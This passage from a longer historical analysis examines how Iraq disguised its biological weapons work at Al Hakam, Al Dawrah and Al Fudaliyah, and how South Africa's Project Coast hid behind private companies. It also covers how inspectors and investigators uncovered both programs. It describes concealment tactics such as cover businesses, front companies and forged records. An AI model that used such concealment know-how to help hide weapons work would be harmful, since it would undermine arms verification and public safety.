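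Iraq's account of Al Hakam soon changed. In May 1991 it said that the plant was repairing old equipment for the future production of vaccines or protein. In September it said that the plant had been working on protein since 1989. Iraq named more products as inspectors kept asking questions. It first mentioned bacterial fertiliser in April 1992 and biopesticide in December 1992, and by April 1994 the plant was also developing starter cultures for food. UNMOVIC thinks Iraq enlarged the story because protein alone was not convincing. A genuine civilian factory may also add products, so the longer list is weak evidence of a cover story. The conflict between the first two accounts is better evidence because it concerns what the plant had been doing before inspectors arrived.

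Al Hakam became a small working factory. Tanker lorries brought brewery waste, and staff recovered the yeast and dried it for animal feed. By Iraq's figures, the plant made about 20 tonnes of feed between 1992 and 1994. It also made 40 to 50 tonnes of biopesticide a year from 1993 to 1995, counting the clay that carried the bacteria. At the end of 1995 it had 210 employees, including 132 technicians, 22 engineers and one person with a doctorate.

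Several outside bodies could vouch for this work. The agriculture college of Baghdad University confirmed that one of the feeds was satisfactory for chickens. A research centre at Tuwaitha supplied the pesticide bacteria and tested each batch, and the Ministry of Agriculture distributed the product to farmers. These partners would have truthfully told an inspector that Al Hakam made feed and pesticide, but they could vouch only for what they received. The Tuwaitha researcher who tested the pesticide had never visited the plant and did not follow up with its managers when the results were disappointing.

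In Tuwaitha's July 1995 test, Al Hakam's pesticide killed fewer than a quarter of the larvae. Laboratories working for the inspectors found that almost all the bacteria in their samples lacked the gene for the toxin that kills insects. One colony did have it, so UNMOVIC accepts that the original strain may have been sound and the bacteria may have lost the gene during production. Farmers disliked the pesticide because they had to apply it by hand, one maize plant at a time, and the fine powder drifted away. Nasser Hindawi, the microbiologist who had directed the protein project, later said that the pesticide was unpopular and did not make a profit.

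A poor product could result from sanctions rather than fraud. Spare parts were scarce, and the breweries that supplied Al Hakam had cut production by three-quarters. The testimony of people involved is stronger evidence of fraud. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had developed the protein work as a cover story, to hide evidence of the weapons program, save the plant from destruction and keep its technical skills. After the 2003 invasion, multiple sources told the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led organisation that searched for Iraq's weapons, that the pesticide work of 1991 to 1996 had been cover for the equipment and capability at Al Hakam.

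The two bodies differed slightly over why the powder was so fine. The Iraq Survey Group never got a good explanation of why the plant could make a powder too fine for efficient use as a pesticide, and it judged that the work had improved skills a weapons program could use. UNMOVIC thought the clay was the most likely reason for the fineness. Both agreed that the pesticide business helped Iraq preserve the plant.

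The civilian work may not have been only a cover, because Iraq put a great deal of effort into it. Late in 1992 Iraq laid the foundations for a much larger protein plant on the site. In June 1995 Iraqi officials travelled abroad to discuss buying an entire protein factory, and by the end of that year the shell of the new plant was essentially complete, though it had no doors, windows, electricity or water. UNMOVIC suggests that Iraq may have meant Al Hakam to make civilian goods when it did not need weapons, much as the Samarra complex could make fertiliser and pesticide. If so, some of the managers may have sincerely wanted to produce feed. An inspector could not have relied on their sincerity, because a plant that made feed in peacetime would still have been available for weapons.

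### What looked wrong in September 1991

The first inspectors at Al Hakam recorded several oddities. Air-defence units surrounded the site, some of the structures resembled bunkers, and the buildings stood in widely spaced groups. Iraq had built the plant very quickly and in isolation, and had equipped it with machinery from other places. The inspectors also doubted that the products made economic sense.

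Some of these features had possible innocent explanations. Iraq had been at war with Iran for most of the 1980s and might have wanted to protect an ordinary factory, and a poor country may well reuse old machinery. The layout was harder to explain, because the site measured about three kilometres by six, far more than a feed plant needs. In 1995 Iraq admitted that the designers had copied the Samarra chemical weapons complex, which had widely spaced buildings and kept research apart from production.

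Al Hakam's planned and actual output fell far short of the demand in its business case. Rihab Taha, who had led the weapons research and became Al Hakam's director in 1992, told inspectors that Iraq needed 200,000 to 250,000 tonnes of single-cell protein a year. The larger plant then under construction was to make about 500 tonnes a year, so Iraq would have needed at least 400 such plants, and Taha had no definite plans for a second. In 1993, its best year, Al Hakam made just under 10 tonnes of feed from brewery waste, about 1/20,000 of the lower estimate.

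The business was strange in other ways. Lorries had to carry the raw materials to a remote desert site. Iraq's military industries commission controlled the plant, although the Ministry of Agriculture was responsible for feed and pesticide. Iraq planned to expand the plant to make protein from petroleum products, a method that UNMOVIC says most producers elsewhere had already abandoned.

By 1995 the inspectors had also noticed gaps in the evidence for Iraq's account of Al Hakam. Iraq claimed that it had intended the site to be one of the world's largest protein plants, but it could not produce any public announcement of the project or any document from the time of construction that identified the plant as purely civilian. No foreign supplier had ever visited. A commercial project of that size normally generates such evidence in the ordinary course of business, and it is difficult to create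 convincingly years later.

All this supported suspicion about Iraq's intentions, but it was not evidence that anyone had made a biological agent. Given the facts they had, the inspectors reasonably thought that Al Hakam might have been the next stage of a weapons program, a stage Iraq had planned but not yet started.

In 1991, inspectors took several samples from equipment at Al Hakam, and an outside laboratory found no biological warfare agents in them. The result seemed to support Iraq's cover story, but Iraq had decontaminated the site before the visit, so the tests showed little more than that the equipment was clean. In 1996, after Iraq had confessed and shown inspectors where it had disposed of its agents, they sampled the plant's dump sites and found elevated levels of anthrax spores.

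Al Hakam's lack of containment was a more persuasive objection. *Iraq and Chemical & Biological Warfare* (Guthrie and Robinson, 2007) relays an account by Tim Trevan, a former UNSCOM official, of a large inspection in April 1994. The inspection report concluded that Al Hakam could not be used for weapons because it lacked proper containment, and that the inspectors now knew everything of substance about Iraq's biological work. Trevan recalled that these conclusions infuriated some members of the team and UNSCOM's analysts.

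Al Hakam's production halls had too little containment for a careful weapons maker, but Iraq took the risk and grew anthrax there anyway. UNSCOM reported that the building for laboratory animals, by contrast, had costly filters on both the incoming and outgoing air. Iraq said these were to prevent the spread of animal diseases, but a feed producer would not need them for feeding trials. A potential supplier told the inspectors that Iraq had ordered a similar system for a laboratory building. Iraq denied this, and when the inspectors asked for the ventilation plans, it said that particular page had been lost.

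The inspectors were also slow to return. They made one limited visit in 1992 and another in 1993, and began regular monitoring only in 1994. By early 1995 they had 16 cameras at the plant. The cameras could show that the staff were making pesticide, but not what they had made in 1990, which was the subject of the dispute.

### The material balance of growth media

In autumn 1994 the inspectors turned from the buildings to Iraq's purchases. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of its part in the 2003 war, recounts that UNSCOM reviewed the whole biological program and tried to draw up a material balance, comparing what Iraq had acquired with what its declared activities could explain. The balance covered equipment and growth media, the nutrient mixtures in which laboratories grow bacteria. Growth media suit this method because bacteria use them up, so a plant that has made a large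 quantity of bacteria must have obtained a large quantity of media.

In 1988 a state purchasing body had imported nearly 39 tonnes of media. Iraq said that it had bought them for the Ministry of Health, whose hospital laboratories use media to diagnose infections. It also declared how much the hospitals used, and although its figures kept changing, the total was always below 200 kilograms a year. The figures from UNSCOM give this balance:

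| Growth media | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Imports in 1988 | Nearly 39 |
| Stock still in Iraq | About 22 |
| Missing | About 17 |
| Declared hospital use over five years | Less than 1 |

At the declared rate, the 1988 purchase would have lasted the hospitals almost two centuries, but the manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four or five years. Even if the hospitals had used only these media for five years, they would have consumed less than one tonne, leaving at least 16 of the missing 17 tonnes unexplained. Iraq had supplied the figure for hospital use and had a strong incentive to make it large, so the comparison favored Iraq.

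The packaging was also unsuitable for hospitals. Media deteriorate quickly once opened, so hospitals normally receive them in packs of up to one kilogram. Iraq's had come in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. Iraq had ordered only a few types, and not the ones its hospitals used most. The types it had bought were suitable for producing the agents in its declared military research.

Iraq answered that the size of the order and the drums was a one-time mistake. It said it had sent the missing 17 tonnes to hospitals around the country in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it after the Gulf War, along with the records of its delivery and use. By this account, hospitals in regions without riots, such as Baghdad, had received none. Iraq also had not sent replacements to the hospitals that lost their supplies, though it still had 22 tonnes, much of it in good condition.

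Iraq first supported its story with documents showing deliveries to a Health Ministry store and to regional health centres. It later admitted it had "recreated" them and said the originals were lost, misplaced or destroyed. The inspectors also found evidence that Iraq had bought more media in large packages in 1989 and 1990, which is hard to reconcile with a one-time mistake. The Ministry of Health kept buying small packs through its own import office. It once bought a few kilograms of two media only months after the state purchasing body had imported two and a quarter tonnes of the same ones. The ministry would not have needed to do this if the large order had been for its hospitals.

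The inspectors checked equipment in a similar way. Iraq acknowledged buying four filling machines in 1989, but only when confronted with evidence, and said they were for a pesticide project at Salman Pak. It claimed that bombing had destroyed them, but it had no scrap to show. It had earlier declared that it moved all the equipment out of Salman Pak before the air war and lost none.

UNSCOM cautiously concluded that there was "a high risk" that Iraq had bought these materials for weapons and had used some of them. The missing media disproved the hospital story, but they did not show where Iraq had used them or how much agent it had made. The case against Al Hakam also depended on its design and on the inspectors' knowledge of its equipment. Still, although a fermenter could plausibly be for feed, hospital use of less than a fifth of a tonne a year could not account for 39 tonnes of media.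 Inspectors could make the same comparison between supply and need for any input that a declared product consumes, including computing power.

### The admission and the defection

The two sides were deadlocked by May 1995. UNSCOM's *Ninth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995) describes a meeting in Baghdad between Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, and Rolf Ekéus, the chairman of UNSCOM. Aziz said that Iraq was cooperating only to get sanctions lifted. He said it would address the biological issue in late June if the inspectors had closed the files on chemical weapons and missiles by then and the prospects for lifting sanctions therefore looked good. Meanwhile, Iraqi officials refused to discuss biology with the specialists Ekéus had brought.

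The June report was favourable enough about chemical weapons and missiles for Iraq to take the next step, which UNSCOM describes in its October report, *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995). On 1 July, Iraqi officials told Ekéus that they had run an offensive biological weapons program and had produced large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam. They still denied having put any agent into weapons.

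Iraq made this admission five weeks before Hussein Kamel left Baghdad on 7 August, though his defection often gets the credit for exposing Al Hakam. UNMOVIC attributes the admission to pressure from the inspectors, whose investigations included the material balance. Sanctions made that pressure effective, because Iraq wanted to sell its oil again and the inspectors would not certify that it had disarmed while 17 tonnes of growth media were missing. Without the embargo, Iraq could have left the question unanswered, as it had for years.

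The first confession was partly another cover story. UNSCOM strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted its figures for agent production and media consumption to account for the missing tonnes. The inspectors had published their own calculation in April, so Iraq knew what total it had to reach. This is a weakness of the method, because an inspected party that knows the size of the gap can write an account to fill it. The inspectors advised Iraq not to submit the declaration, but Iraq submitted it on 4 August.

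Kamel arrived in Jordan four days later. Iraq then claimed that he had hidden important information from the UN and Iraq's own senior leaders. On 17 August it withdrew the new declaration and admitted a much larger program, with more agents and more sites. It said it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents shortly before the Gulf War. Three days later, an Iraqi general asked Ekéus to stop at a farm that he said belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, Ekéus's team found boxes containing more than half a million pages of documents, mostly about nuclear weapons but some about the biological program.

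UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) records that Ekéus met Kamel in Amman on the evening of 22 August. Iraq had therefore made its main new admissions before Kamel spoke to the inspectors, apparently because it expected him to reveal them. The defection exposed the filled weapons and the other production sites, but the inspectors' work had already exposed production at Al Hakam.

The inspectors had already seen some of the biological weapons without recognising them. In October 1991, chemical inspectors supervised the destruction of dozens of empty bombs with black stripes and an unusual internal coating, which marked them as biological. In 1992, other inspectors counted the remains of biological missile warheads as chemical ones, because Iraq had declared them as chemical and they looked the same. The inspectors might have sampled the fragments then if they had doubted Iraq's declarations.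 When they sampled them after the confession, they found DNA from anthrax bacteria.

In UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), a review of its work, the commission acknowledged that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for its first four years. Its earlier positive findings had generally relied on taking Iraq's declarations at face value. Even in 1999 it could not present a full material balance for biological weapons, because Iraq had destroyed its stocks in secret and destroyed or withheld the records, leaving no firm figures for either side of the balance. The balance had been good enough to disprove a false account, but the commission could not use it to confirm that an account was accurate.

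In December 1995, UNSCOM told Iraq to stop all work at Al Hakam. According to UNSCOM's *Tenth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995), Aziz accepted in principle that some destruction might be necessary but appealed for the longest possible delay. The civilian business had preserved Al Hakam for about five years by mid-1996, when Iraq demolished the entire complex under UN supervision, including the unfinished protein plant.

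### Al Dawrah and Al Fudaliyah

Al Dawrah already made a vaccine against foot-and-mouth disease, which is endemic in Iraq, so it did not need an invented business as cover. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq wanted to produce more biological agents quickly, and the Technical Research Centre took over the plant. The Iraq Survey Group calls this a "compulsory acquisition". The program made botulinum toxin and researched three viruses there.

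Inspectors visited Al Dawrah from September 1991 and recognised that it could produce biological warfare agents. Any similar vaccine plant could do the same, so this capability did not show that Al Dawrah had been used for weapons. The questions that had raised suspicion at Al Hakam had satisfactory answers at Al Dawrah, since Iraq needed the vaccine, the plant was in a suburb of the capital, and a foreign contractor knew what it had built. In the April 1994 report that Trevan described, inspectors even concluded that Al Dawrah was not capable of making biological weapons.

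Iraq renovated its weapons sites before the UN arrived, which may be why the inspectors saw no sign of the brick walls it had put up in 1990. UNMOVIC notes that nobody sampled the equipment extensively before 1995, and implies that sampling might have revealed the toxin work. That is possible, but Iraq had cleaned Al Dawrah too, and early sampling at Al Hakam had found nothing even though weapons work had gone on there for much longer.

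Inspectors might have had a better chance with records and interviews. The pause in vaccine production should have left a gap in Al Dawrah's records, and its regular staff presumably knew that other people had taken over part of the building. But the pause came during the embargo, as war approached, when any Iraqi factory might have stopped work, so an inspector would have needed some reason to look for a different explanation.

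The growth-media balance helped inspectors only indirectly. It covered all of Iraq's imports, so it would have included any media the program used at Al Dawrah. This is an advantage over inspecting buildings one at a time, because even a short diversion consumes material. But inspectors could not tell from the missing 17 tonnes which of Iraq's many fermentation plants had used them. By October 1995 UNSCOM was monitoring 79 biological sites, including breweries, dairies and university laboratories.

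Al Fudaliyah, an agricultural and water research centre north-east of Baghdad, was harder still to detect. The program used it to make aflatoxin, a poison from moulds, without significantly altering the buildings. The inspectors who went there did not know of its role and took no samples. The one visible link with the weapons program was that Iraq moved fermenters and tanks from Al Fudaliyah to Al Hakam after the first inspection of Al Hakam in autumn 1991. But Iraq was collecting equipment from several civilian organisations at the time, so the transfer did not stand out.

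Iraq admitted the role of both sites only after Kamel's defection. In 1996 it destroyed the equipment and materials at the sites that the weapons program had used, and the inspectors had Al Dawrah's air-handling system permanently disabled. They did not require Iraq to demolish the two sites, although it had demolished Al Hakam.

Foreign intelligence did not help the inspectors find Al Hakam, Al Dawrah or Al Fudaliyah. Governments gave them tips about various suspected sites, some with supposed underground structures, but UNMOVIC reports that none of the sites inspected on this basis had taken part in the biological weapons program. The inspectors knew of all three plants from Iraq's own declaration of May 1991, which listed facilities that worked with micro-organisms or had fermentation equipment. Iraq could truthfully list the plants on those grounds without admitting what it had used them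 for.

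## Project Coast: South Africa's private research companies

South Africa's military set up its weapons laboratories as private companies and hid its control of them, whereas Iraq never hid that Al Hakam and Al Dawrah belonged to the state. The South African military chose this arrangement partly because of a mistaken report. In 1981 the Defence Council secretly sent Wouter Basson, a young military doctor, abroad to learn how other countries ran chemical and biological warfare programs. He reported that they left offensive research to civilian fronts and used top-secret military laboratories only to turn the results into weapons. In fact, Western armed forces developed chemical weapons within their own structures, as Gould and Folb explain in *The South African Chemical and Biological Warfare Program* (2000). Basson's account nevertheless became the model for South Africa's program, code-named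 Project Coast, which he ran as project officer.

It is unclear where Basson got the idea. Gould and Folb, who both took part in an official investigation of the program, know of little from his 1981 trips besides notes on a congress in San Antonio, Texas, and an itinerary for a visit to chemical and biological warfare facilities in Taiwan. The South African program resembled neither the American nor the Taiwanese one. Basson's description fits Biopreparat better, and his orders told him to seek out organisations that knew about Eastern Bloc weapons. But Gould and Folb report nothing suggesting he had heard of Biopreparat. He may also have had his own reasons to favour the arrangement. In *South Africa's chemical and biological warfare programme 1981* (2005), a doctoral thesis that draws on more than 50 interviews, Gould argues that the people involved cynically designed the program to serve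 their own objectives.

Military leaders said they needed the program because of the war in Angola, where South African troops had captured Cuban vehicles with air filters, gas masks and nerve gas antidotes. This equipment was defensive, but the military took it as a sign that the Cubans intended to use chemical weapons. The military also wanted new agents for crowd control after police killed schoolchildren in the Soweto protests of 1976. The minister of defence approved the program late in 1981. The planners had expected help from ARMSCOR, the state arms manufacturer, but its officials considered the work too sensitive, so the defence force took it on alone.

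South Africa ratified the BWC in 1975. Gould concludes that the treaty did not stop the biological program but influenced its structure, because the planners wanted to avoid detection at home and abroad. The convention had a similar effect in the Soviet Union.

### The three main companies

Delta G Scientific, founded in April 1982, researched and produced chemical agents. Roodeplaat Research Laboratories, founded in November 1982, did the biological work. Infladel, founded in June 1984, only handled administration and passed money from a secret defence account to the two laboratories. In 1989 the military replaced it with two companies, D. John Truter Financial Consultants and Sefmed Information Services, which divided the finances and the administration between them. Many other firms supported the program. UNIDIR, the UN disarmament research institute, refers to a "myriad of front companies"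 in its summary of Gould and Folb's *Project Coast* (2002).

Infladel made the military's money harder to trace. Roodeplaat could have told a visitor that Infladel, another private company, paid its bills, and the visitor would then have needed Infladel's accounts to connect it to the defence force.

Both laboratories were small. Delta G had 120 employees between April 1986 and 1997, and Roodeplaat had about 43 professional and technical staff, not counting assistants, cleaners and maintenance workers. Vector, one of Biopreparat's institutes, had 4,200. A company the size of Roodeplaat is unremarkable in a country with universities, farms and a drug industry. It could still do great harm because much of its work was on poisons for killing individuals, which do not require a factory.

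Basson identified the leading scientists, a military committee approved them, and the scientists helped recruit their colleagues. Roodeplaat's first managing director was Daan Goosen, who had run an animal research centre for the University of Pretoria's medical faculty. He hired many of his staff from universities, particularly his own. According to Gould and Folb, Basson asked Goosen to set up a testing facility in 1983, so Roodeplaat may have existed on paper for some months before it had a laboratory.

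Civilian scientists had worked for the military before the companies existed. Goosen told investigators that his research centre and the university's veterinary faculty did military research, and that the directors of such institutions understood they would spend money on military projects. In return, the military assigned these institutions conscripts who had qualified as microbiologists, geneticists or vets. The government could have put Project Coast there, much as Iraq used Al Fudaliyah, but a company can control access more easily than a university laboratory, where students, visitors and colleagues ask questions.

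### What private status bought

Goosen testified that the companies could attract top scientists, which military pay would not have done. The scientists could also spend a substantial part of their time on their own research. Because they appeared to work for a private firm, they had free access to foreign colleagues, some of whom might have refused to deal with the apartheid government's military. The companies could also obtain substances that an army unit could not, a considerable advantage because South Africa had been under a mandatory UN arms embargo since 1977.

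The foreign contacts and purchases depended on deception. Daniel Knobel, the surgeon general and Basson's superior as manager of the project, testified that the important thing was for foreign agents and suppliers never to know that the defence force was involved. The higher pay did not require deception, since a government can also pay civilian scientists well in an institute it openly owns.

Basson built much of the foreign network himself. When he applied for bail in 1997, he said he had contacts in the Danish, Swiss and British intelligence services, had negotiated with an East German agent for a peptide synthesiser, and had spent up to four weeks at the Russian Academy of Sciences in Moscow. Some of this may be boasting. Gould and Folb found no other support for his claim about the academy, although a military document mentions a visit to Moscow in February 1991. They also report evidence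 that foreigners Basson recruited laundered money through their own accounts.

Dealings like these leave witnesses outside the sponsor's control. A supplier who does not know the real buyer still knows what it sold, and a bank has a record of the payment. A potential supplier told UNSCOM about the filters Iraq ordered for Al Hakam, and investigators of a front company can seek similar help.

### Three kinds of work at Roodeplaat

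Former Roodeplaat scientists divided their work into "hard" projects for the military, "soft" projects for commercial customers, and in-house projects. The commercial work allowed the company to describe part of its business truthfully. The in-house projects presumably helped it keep good scientists, who were drawn to the job partly by the chance to do their own work.

The best information about the military work comes from Schalk van Rensburg, a Roodeplaat scientist who testified in 1998 to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, the body that investigated abuses under apartheid. He discussed a list of 163 projects that Roodeplaat had started for the military in 1985, in 1986 and from 1990 onward. His percentages imply roughly these numbers:

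| Subject | Van Rensburg's figure | Approximate number of projects |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially lethal toxins | 66% of the list | 108 |
| Treatments and neutralising agents | 6% of the toxin projects | 6 or 7 |
| Fertility and fertility control | 18% of the list | 29 |

Van Rensburg said that most of the toxin projects were toxicity studies in animals, followed by studies in which the scientists prepared toxins. Laboratories that test drugs or pesticides also study toxicity in animals, so a visitor who saw one of these experiments would have learned little from it. The full list of projects is more revealing, because a defensive program needs to know how poisons work in order to treat people, and Roodeplaat had about 16 toxin projects for every one on treatment. Goosen added that the military wanted toxins that doctors could not detect or trace after death, which has no defensive purpose.

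The list has no projects from 1987 to 1989 and covers only military work, so it does not show what share of Roodeplaat's business was commercial.

Roodeplaat's fertility research had both a respectable purpose and a sinister one. Van Rensburg and Goosen understood that the military wanted a contraceptive to give selected women without their knowledge. Basson told van Rensburg that it was for women fighting with UNITA, the Angolan movement that South Africa supported. Van Rensburg doubted this, but he knew that the World Health Organization backed contraceptive research and thought the project might make money for Roodeplaat. He also expected no results for at least ten years, so he saw little risk of misuse soon. The project had produced nothing usable by the time the military sold the company. Some press reports in 1998 wrongly claimed that Roodeplaat had made a vaccine that worked only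 on black women.

A 1989 document, later known as the Sales List, gives more direct evidence of what Roodeplaat's military customers received. André Immelman, the vet who directed Roodeplaat's military research, kept the list as a record of products for police and military operators, including poisoned cigarettes and drinks. He said Basson had introduced him to several people by code name and asked him to supply them with toxins. Witnesses later identified three of them as policemen. Even Knobel, who maintained that the program had never sought an offensive biological capability, said such items would not form part of a legitimate defensive program.

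Gould and Folb found no evidence that Roodeplaat made biological agents on a large scale, though it held enough cholera and other bacteria to cause epidemics. A check on bulk materials, such as UNSCOM's accounting of growth media, would probably have found nothing unusual there. The same kind of check would have been more likely to find something at Delta G, since Project Coast had produced 20 tons of CR, a powerful tear gas, by 1989.

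### Who was deceived

The companies' secrecy requirement weakened their cover among their own staff. Instead of a system as elaborate as the Soviet clearance levels, the companies required all recruits to sign documents swearing them to secrecy. A firm that tests products for farmers has little reason to ask this of everyone, and the documents alerted most of the staff to the military's involvement.

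Scientists who knew that the military was involved did not necessarily know about the assassinations. They worked on a need-to-know basis and often did not learn what became of their results. Many believed that their country was at war and that their work was patriotic. Johan Koekemoer, who headed research at Delta G, compared it with the work of the British and American military laboratories. Others later had ethical doubts but stayed because they needed their jobs. According to Immelman, Basson told the scientists that they were as free of guilt as a gun dealer whose customer misuses a revolver, a comparison that is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were supposed to think they were working on defence.

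The supervising committee included the chief of the defence force, the surgeon general, and the chiefs of staff for finance and intelligence. It met once a year and, after 1981, only to discuss budgets. Basson was its secretary, so the officers who were supposed to supervise him relied on him for their documents. Knobel testified that they lacked the scientific knowledge to discuss individual experiments. Instead, they heard general reports, for example that the project had finished studying all irritating agents. They also did not want to know which people or countries Basson dealt with, or the details of his foreign bank accounts.

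Scientists from the laboratories were supposed to explain their needs to Basson in a technical working group, and he would take their requests to the committee. But Basson was the group's only constant member. Roodeplaat scientists told Gould and Folb that they seldom had such meetings, and scientists who testified at Basson's trial denied knowing that the group existed.

Senior officers had reason to exaggerate their ignorance once prosecutors took an interest in Project Coast. Gould and Folb, writing during the trial, could not tell whether Basson had worked unsupervised or whether this account protected his superiors. Gould later found the committee's minutes short on detail and thought its members had recorded only what they needed to show that they controlled the money. She also found the military papers so consistently vague that she thought the wording was probably deliberate, allowing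 both writer and reader to deny knowledge later.

At least one document suggests that the leadership knew the essentials. In August 1991 Basson wrote a paper authorising the sale of the project's assets, and the chief of the defence force and the ministers of defence and finance signed it. In the paper he complained that Roodeplaat's scientists were "not trained to think strategically" and that they believed South Africa would have to go along with Western efforts to ban chemical and biological weapons. South Africa had already been a party to the ban on biological weapons for almost 16 years. The signatories may not have known about particular poisons, but they could hardly have mistaken Roodeplaat for an ordinary private laboratory.

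The disguise was meant mainly for foreigners, and it was only partly successful with them too. It apparently worked well enough on suppliers and scientists. But Gould concludes that the United States had enough information to know about the program and didn't press South Africa to end it until 1993, shortly before the country's first democratic election. She attributes the delay to political expediency. Knobel said that the American and British representatives who urged President F.W. de Klerk to close the program that year feared it would pass to the African National Congress (ANC), the liberation movement likely to win the election. If Gould is right, the companies were protected partly by foreign governments' reluctance to raise the matter.

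### Dependence on one hidden customer

Delta G and Roodeplaat looked like private companies, but they could not have survived without military contracts. This dependence was the clearest sign that they were fronts, and it would have appeared in their accounts even if nothing in their laboratories had looked suspicious. An investigator would need to find out who paid the company and whether it could keep its staff without that customer.

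Many honest companies would fail the same test. A parts maker may sell everything to one car manufacturer, and a young biotechnology firm may rely on one investor's money for years. But they can normally name the customer or investor, who can confirm what it paid for and show what it received. Anyone tracing Roodeplaat's money would have found Infladel, an administrative company with no evident use for 108 studies of lethal toxins, which is more suspicious than dependence on one customer alone.

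An investigator who got this far would have found military involvement but not necessarily a weapons program. Armed forces also pay for secret research on gas masks and antidotes, and Project Coast did have a defensive side. To distinguish weapons research from defensive work, the investigator would still need something like van Rensburg's list of projects.

Ordinary auditing could not reveal what the companies were doing. Representatives of the state's auditor general sometimes attended meetings of the supervising committee, and the companies had their own auditor, Petro Theron. But Theron testified that only Basson knew which substances the project was to buy, what they cost, and whether and how anyone used them. An auditor in that position can match payments to documents but cannot tell whether the goods were worth the price or even existed.

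### The sale of the companies

The military had planned from the start to privatize the companies, which were private only in name. It began preparing them for sale in March 1988 and by September had restructured their balance sheets to create what it called manageable commercial packages. Political change then made the sale more urgent. In February 1990 de Klerk lifted the ban on the ANC and other opposition groups. The following month, after a briefing on Project Coast, he ordered it to stop producing lethal agents but allowed work on irritating and incapacitating ones to continue.

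From April 1990 the military cancelled its research contracts with the companies, and on 30 August 1991 it sold them to their managers and workers. Gould and Folb put "sold" in quotation marks. A parliamentary committee that included the finance minister and three other ministers received a submission about the sale only in September.

A laboratory that has just lost its only large customer is worth little as a business, but its buildings and equipment still have value, and the state had paid for these. Whether the buyers got a bargain therefore depended on the price and any final payments from the military. Gould finds that a few individuals benefited financially from the hasty closure of the program and that nobody supervised it adequately. Prosecutors later based two fraud charges against Basson on the privatisation, but the court acquitted him of both.

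Delta G kept working for Basson after the sale. Koekemoer testified that the company made 912 kilograms of MDMA (ecstasy) in 1992 and 1993. He did not think it was a suitable incapacitating agent, but said that Basson and Philip Mijburgh, Delta G's managing director, had put him under tremendous pressure. Delta G made its last delivery to Basson in February 1993, a year and a half after the managers and workers had supposedly taken over. An investigator who checked only the shareholder register would have concluded that the military connection was over.

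### From the closure to Basson's arrest

As Project Coast closed, South Africa was about to sign the Chemical Weapons Convention, so on 11 January 1993 the defence minister ordered the destruction of all incapacitating agents and the chemicals for making them. An official certified that this had happened on 27 January. Yet in February the supervising committee made 6.6 million rand available to buy starter chemicals from Croatia. When the auditor general asked the military to explain money spent on 500 kilograms of methaqualone, a sedative also used as a street drug, it produced a chronology of its Croatian dealings. The military had supposedly destroyed this same methaqualone in January. Gould and Folb think these contradictions cast doubt on whether the destruction took place as certified.

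James (2026) reports in *De Klerk shocked when Project Coast revealed as apartheid biological weapons programme* that de Klerk was shocked to learn of the program and moved to suspend those involved. In March 1990 he had received a briefing written by Basson, so any later shock must have been about things it left out. The defence force dismissed Basson on 31 March 1993 but immediately rehired him for a year to finish outstanding work.

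Basson also did business in Libya in these years. In 1995 Britain and the United States told South Africa they were concerned that he had been passing on his knowledge of chemical and biological warfare there. In October the cabinet, by then under President Nelson Mandela, had the military rehire him. The timing suggests that the government wanted to monitor him. A front company can disappear and leave its most knowledgeable people looking for work, whereas Biopreparat's institutes still had buildings and staff that foreign donors could fund.

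The program became public because of a drugs case. In January 1997 narcotics police arrested Basson on suspicion of dealing ecstasy. Shortly afterwards, investigators found four trunks of Project Coast documents, including the Sales List, at an associate's home. The National Intelligence Agency seized the trunks and shared the documents with the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, the attorney general and the Office for Serious Economic Offences, a state body that investigated complex fraud. All three opened investigations.

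The financial investigators examined whether Basson had cheated his own employer, which arms inspectors seldom look for. The state alleged that he had set up an international network of companies to defraud the project. To prove this, prosecutors had to show who owned each company and where its money went, and testimony in the first half of 2000 linked Basson to many companies and contacts abroad. The fraud case therefore exposed parts of the network that the government might otherwise have kept secret on defence grounds.

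The new political order gave insiders a reason to talk, because the commission could grant amnesty to people who applied. Late in 1997 Gould, then one of its investigators, came across an application from Jan Lourens, a scientist who had developed assassination devices for the program. Lourens knew that the program's secrets would come out and that exposure would end his career. He explained how the companies worked and named his former colleagues, which gave the commission enough to start investigating the program. Unlike Pasechnik, who had to defect to Britain to reveal what he knew about Biopreparat, Lourens could go to an official body in his own country.

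The commission held public hearings in June and July 1998. Scientists, company directors, Knobel and Basson all testified, and much of what outsiders know about the companies comes from these sessions. Gould and Folb call the hearing the first in the world at which a military establishment had to account fully and openly for such a program. However, it was not completely open, since a foreign ministry representative attended to protect sensitive relations and the commission did not hear details of the British and American protests. Its final report concluded that the surgeon general and his colleagues on the supervising committee had either lost control of the program or been "complicit in the program's criminal aberrations".

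### The acquittal and the misconduct case

Basson's criminal trial began in Pretoria in October 1999. Gould and Folb count 64 charges, including 12 of murder, while Daily Maverick (2026) gives the total as 67. Judge Willie Hartzenberg dropped six charges early on. Some concerned killings in Namibia, where a 1989 amnesty covered South African forces. Others concerned alleged plots in London, Mozambique and Swaziland, which he ruled outside the court's jurisdiction.

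Hartzenberg acquitted Basson of all remaining charges in 2002. The prosecutor, Anton Ackermann, had accused Hartzenberg of bias and asked him to step down four months into the trial, but he refused. The state appealed to the two highest courts with limited success and did not prosecute Basson again, according to the law article *Twenty years an accused*. James (2026), in *How Mbeki's NPA failed to hold Wouter Basson accountable*, blames the failure on legal missteps, political caution and problems with the evidence.

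Judge Hartzenberg argued that there was no case to answer because nobody in the old South African army had suspected Basson of fraud, according to a report by Chris McGreal recounted in Daily Maverick. But by Knobel's account, the army had chosen not to know about the foreign accounts, so it was in no position to suspect anything. Its lack of complaint is therefore weaker evidence of Basson's honesty than an employer's would normally be. A sponsor that hides a program this thoroughly may be unable to show later which spending it authorised. That uncertainty helps a guilty manager escape conviction and makes it hard for an innocent one to clear his name.

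The professional case against Basson has lasted much longer than the trial. The Health Professions Council of South Africa (HPCSA), which regulates doctors, began its inquiry in 2007. According to the council's *An update on the case of Dr Wouter Basson*, its committee dismissed three of the six charges in January 2012 and found him guilty of unprofessional conduct in December 2013. Basson's defence was that he had acted as a soldier, not as a doctor, although the companies had existed to make military work look civilian. The committee decided that military orders did not release him from a doctor's duties.

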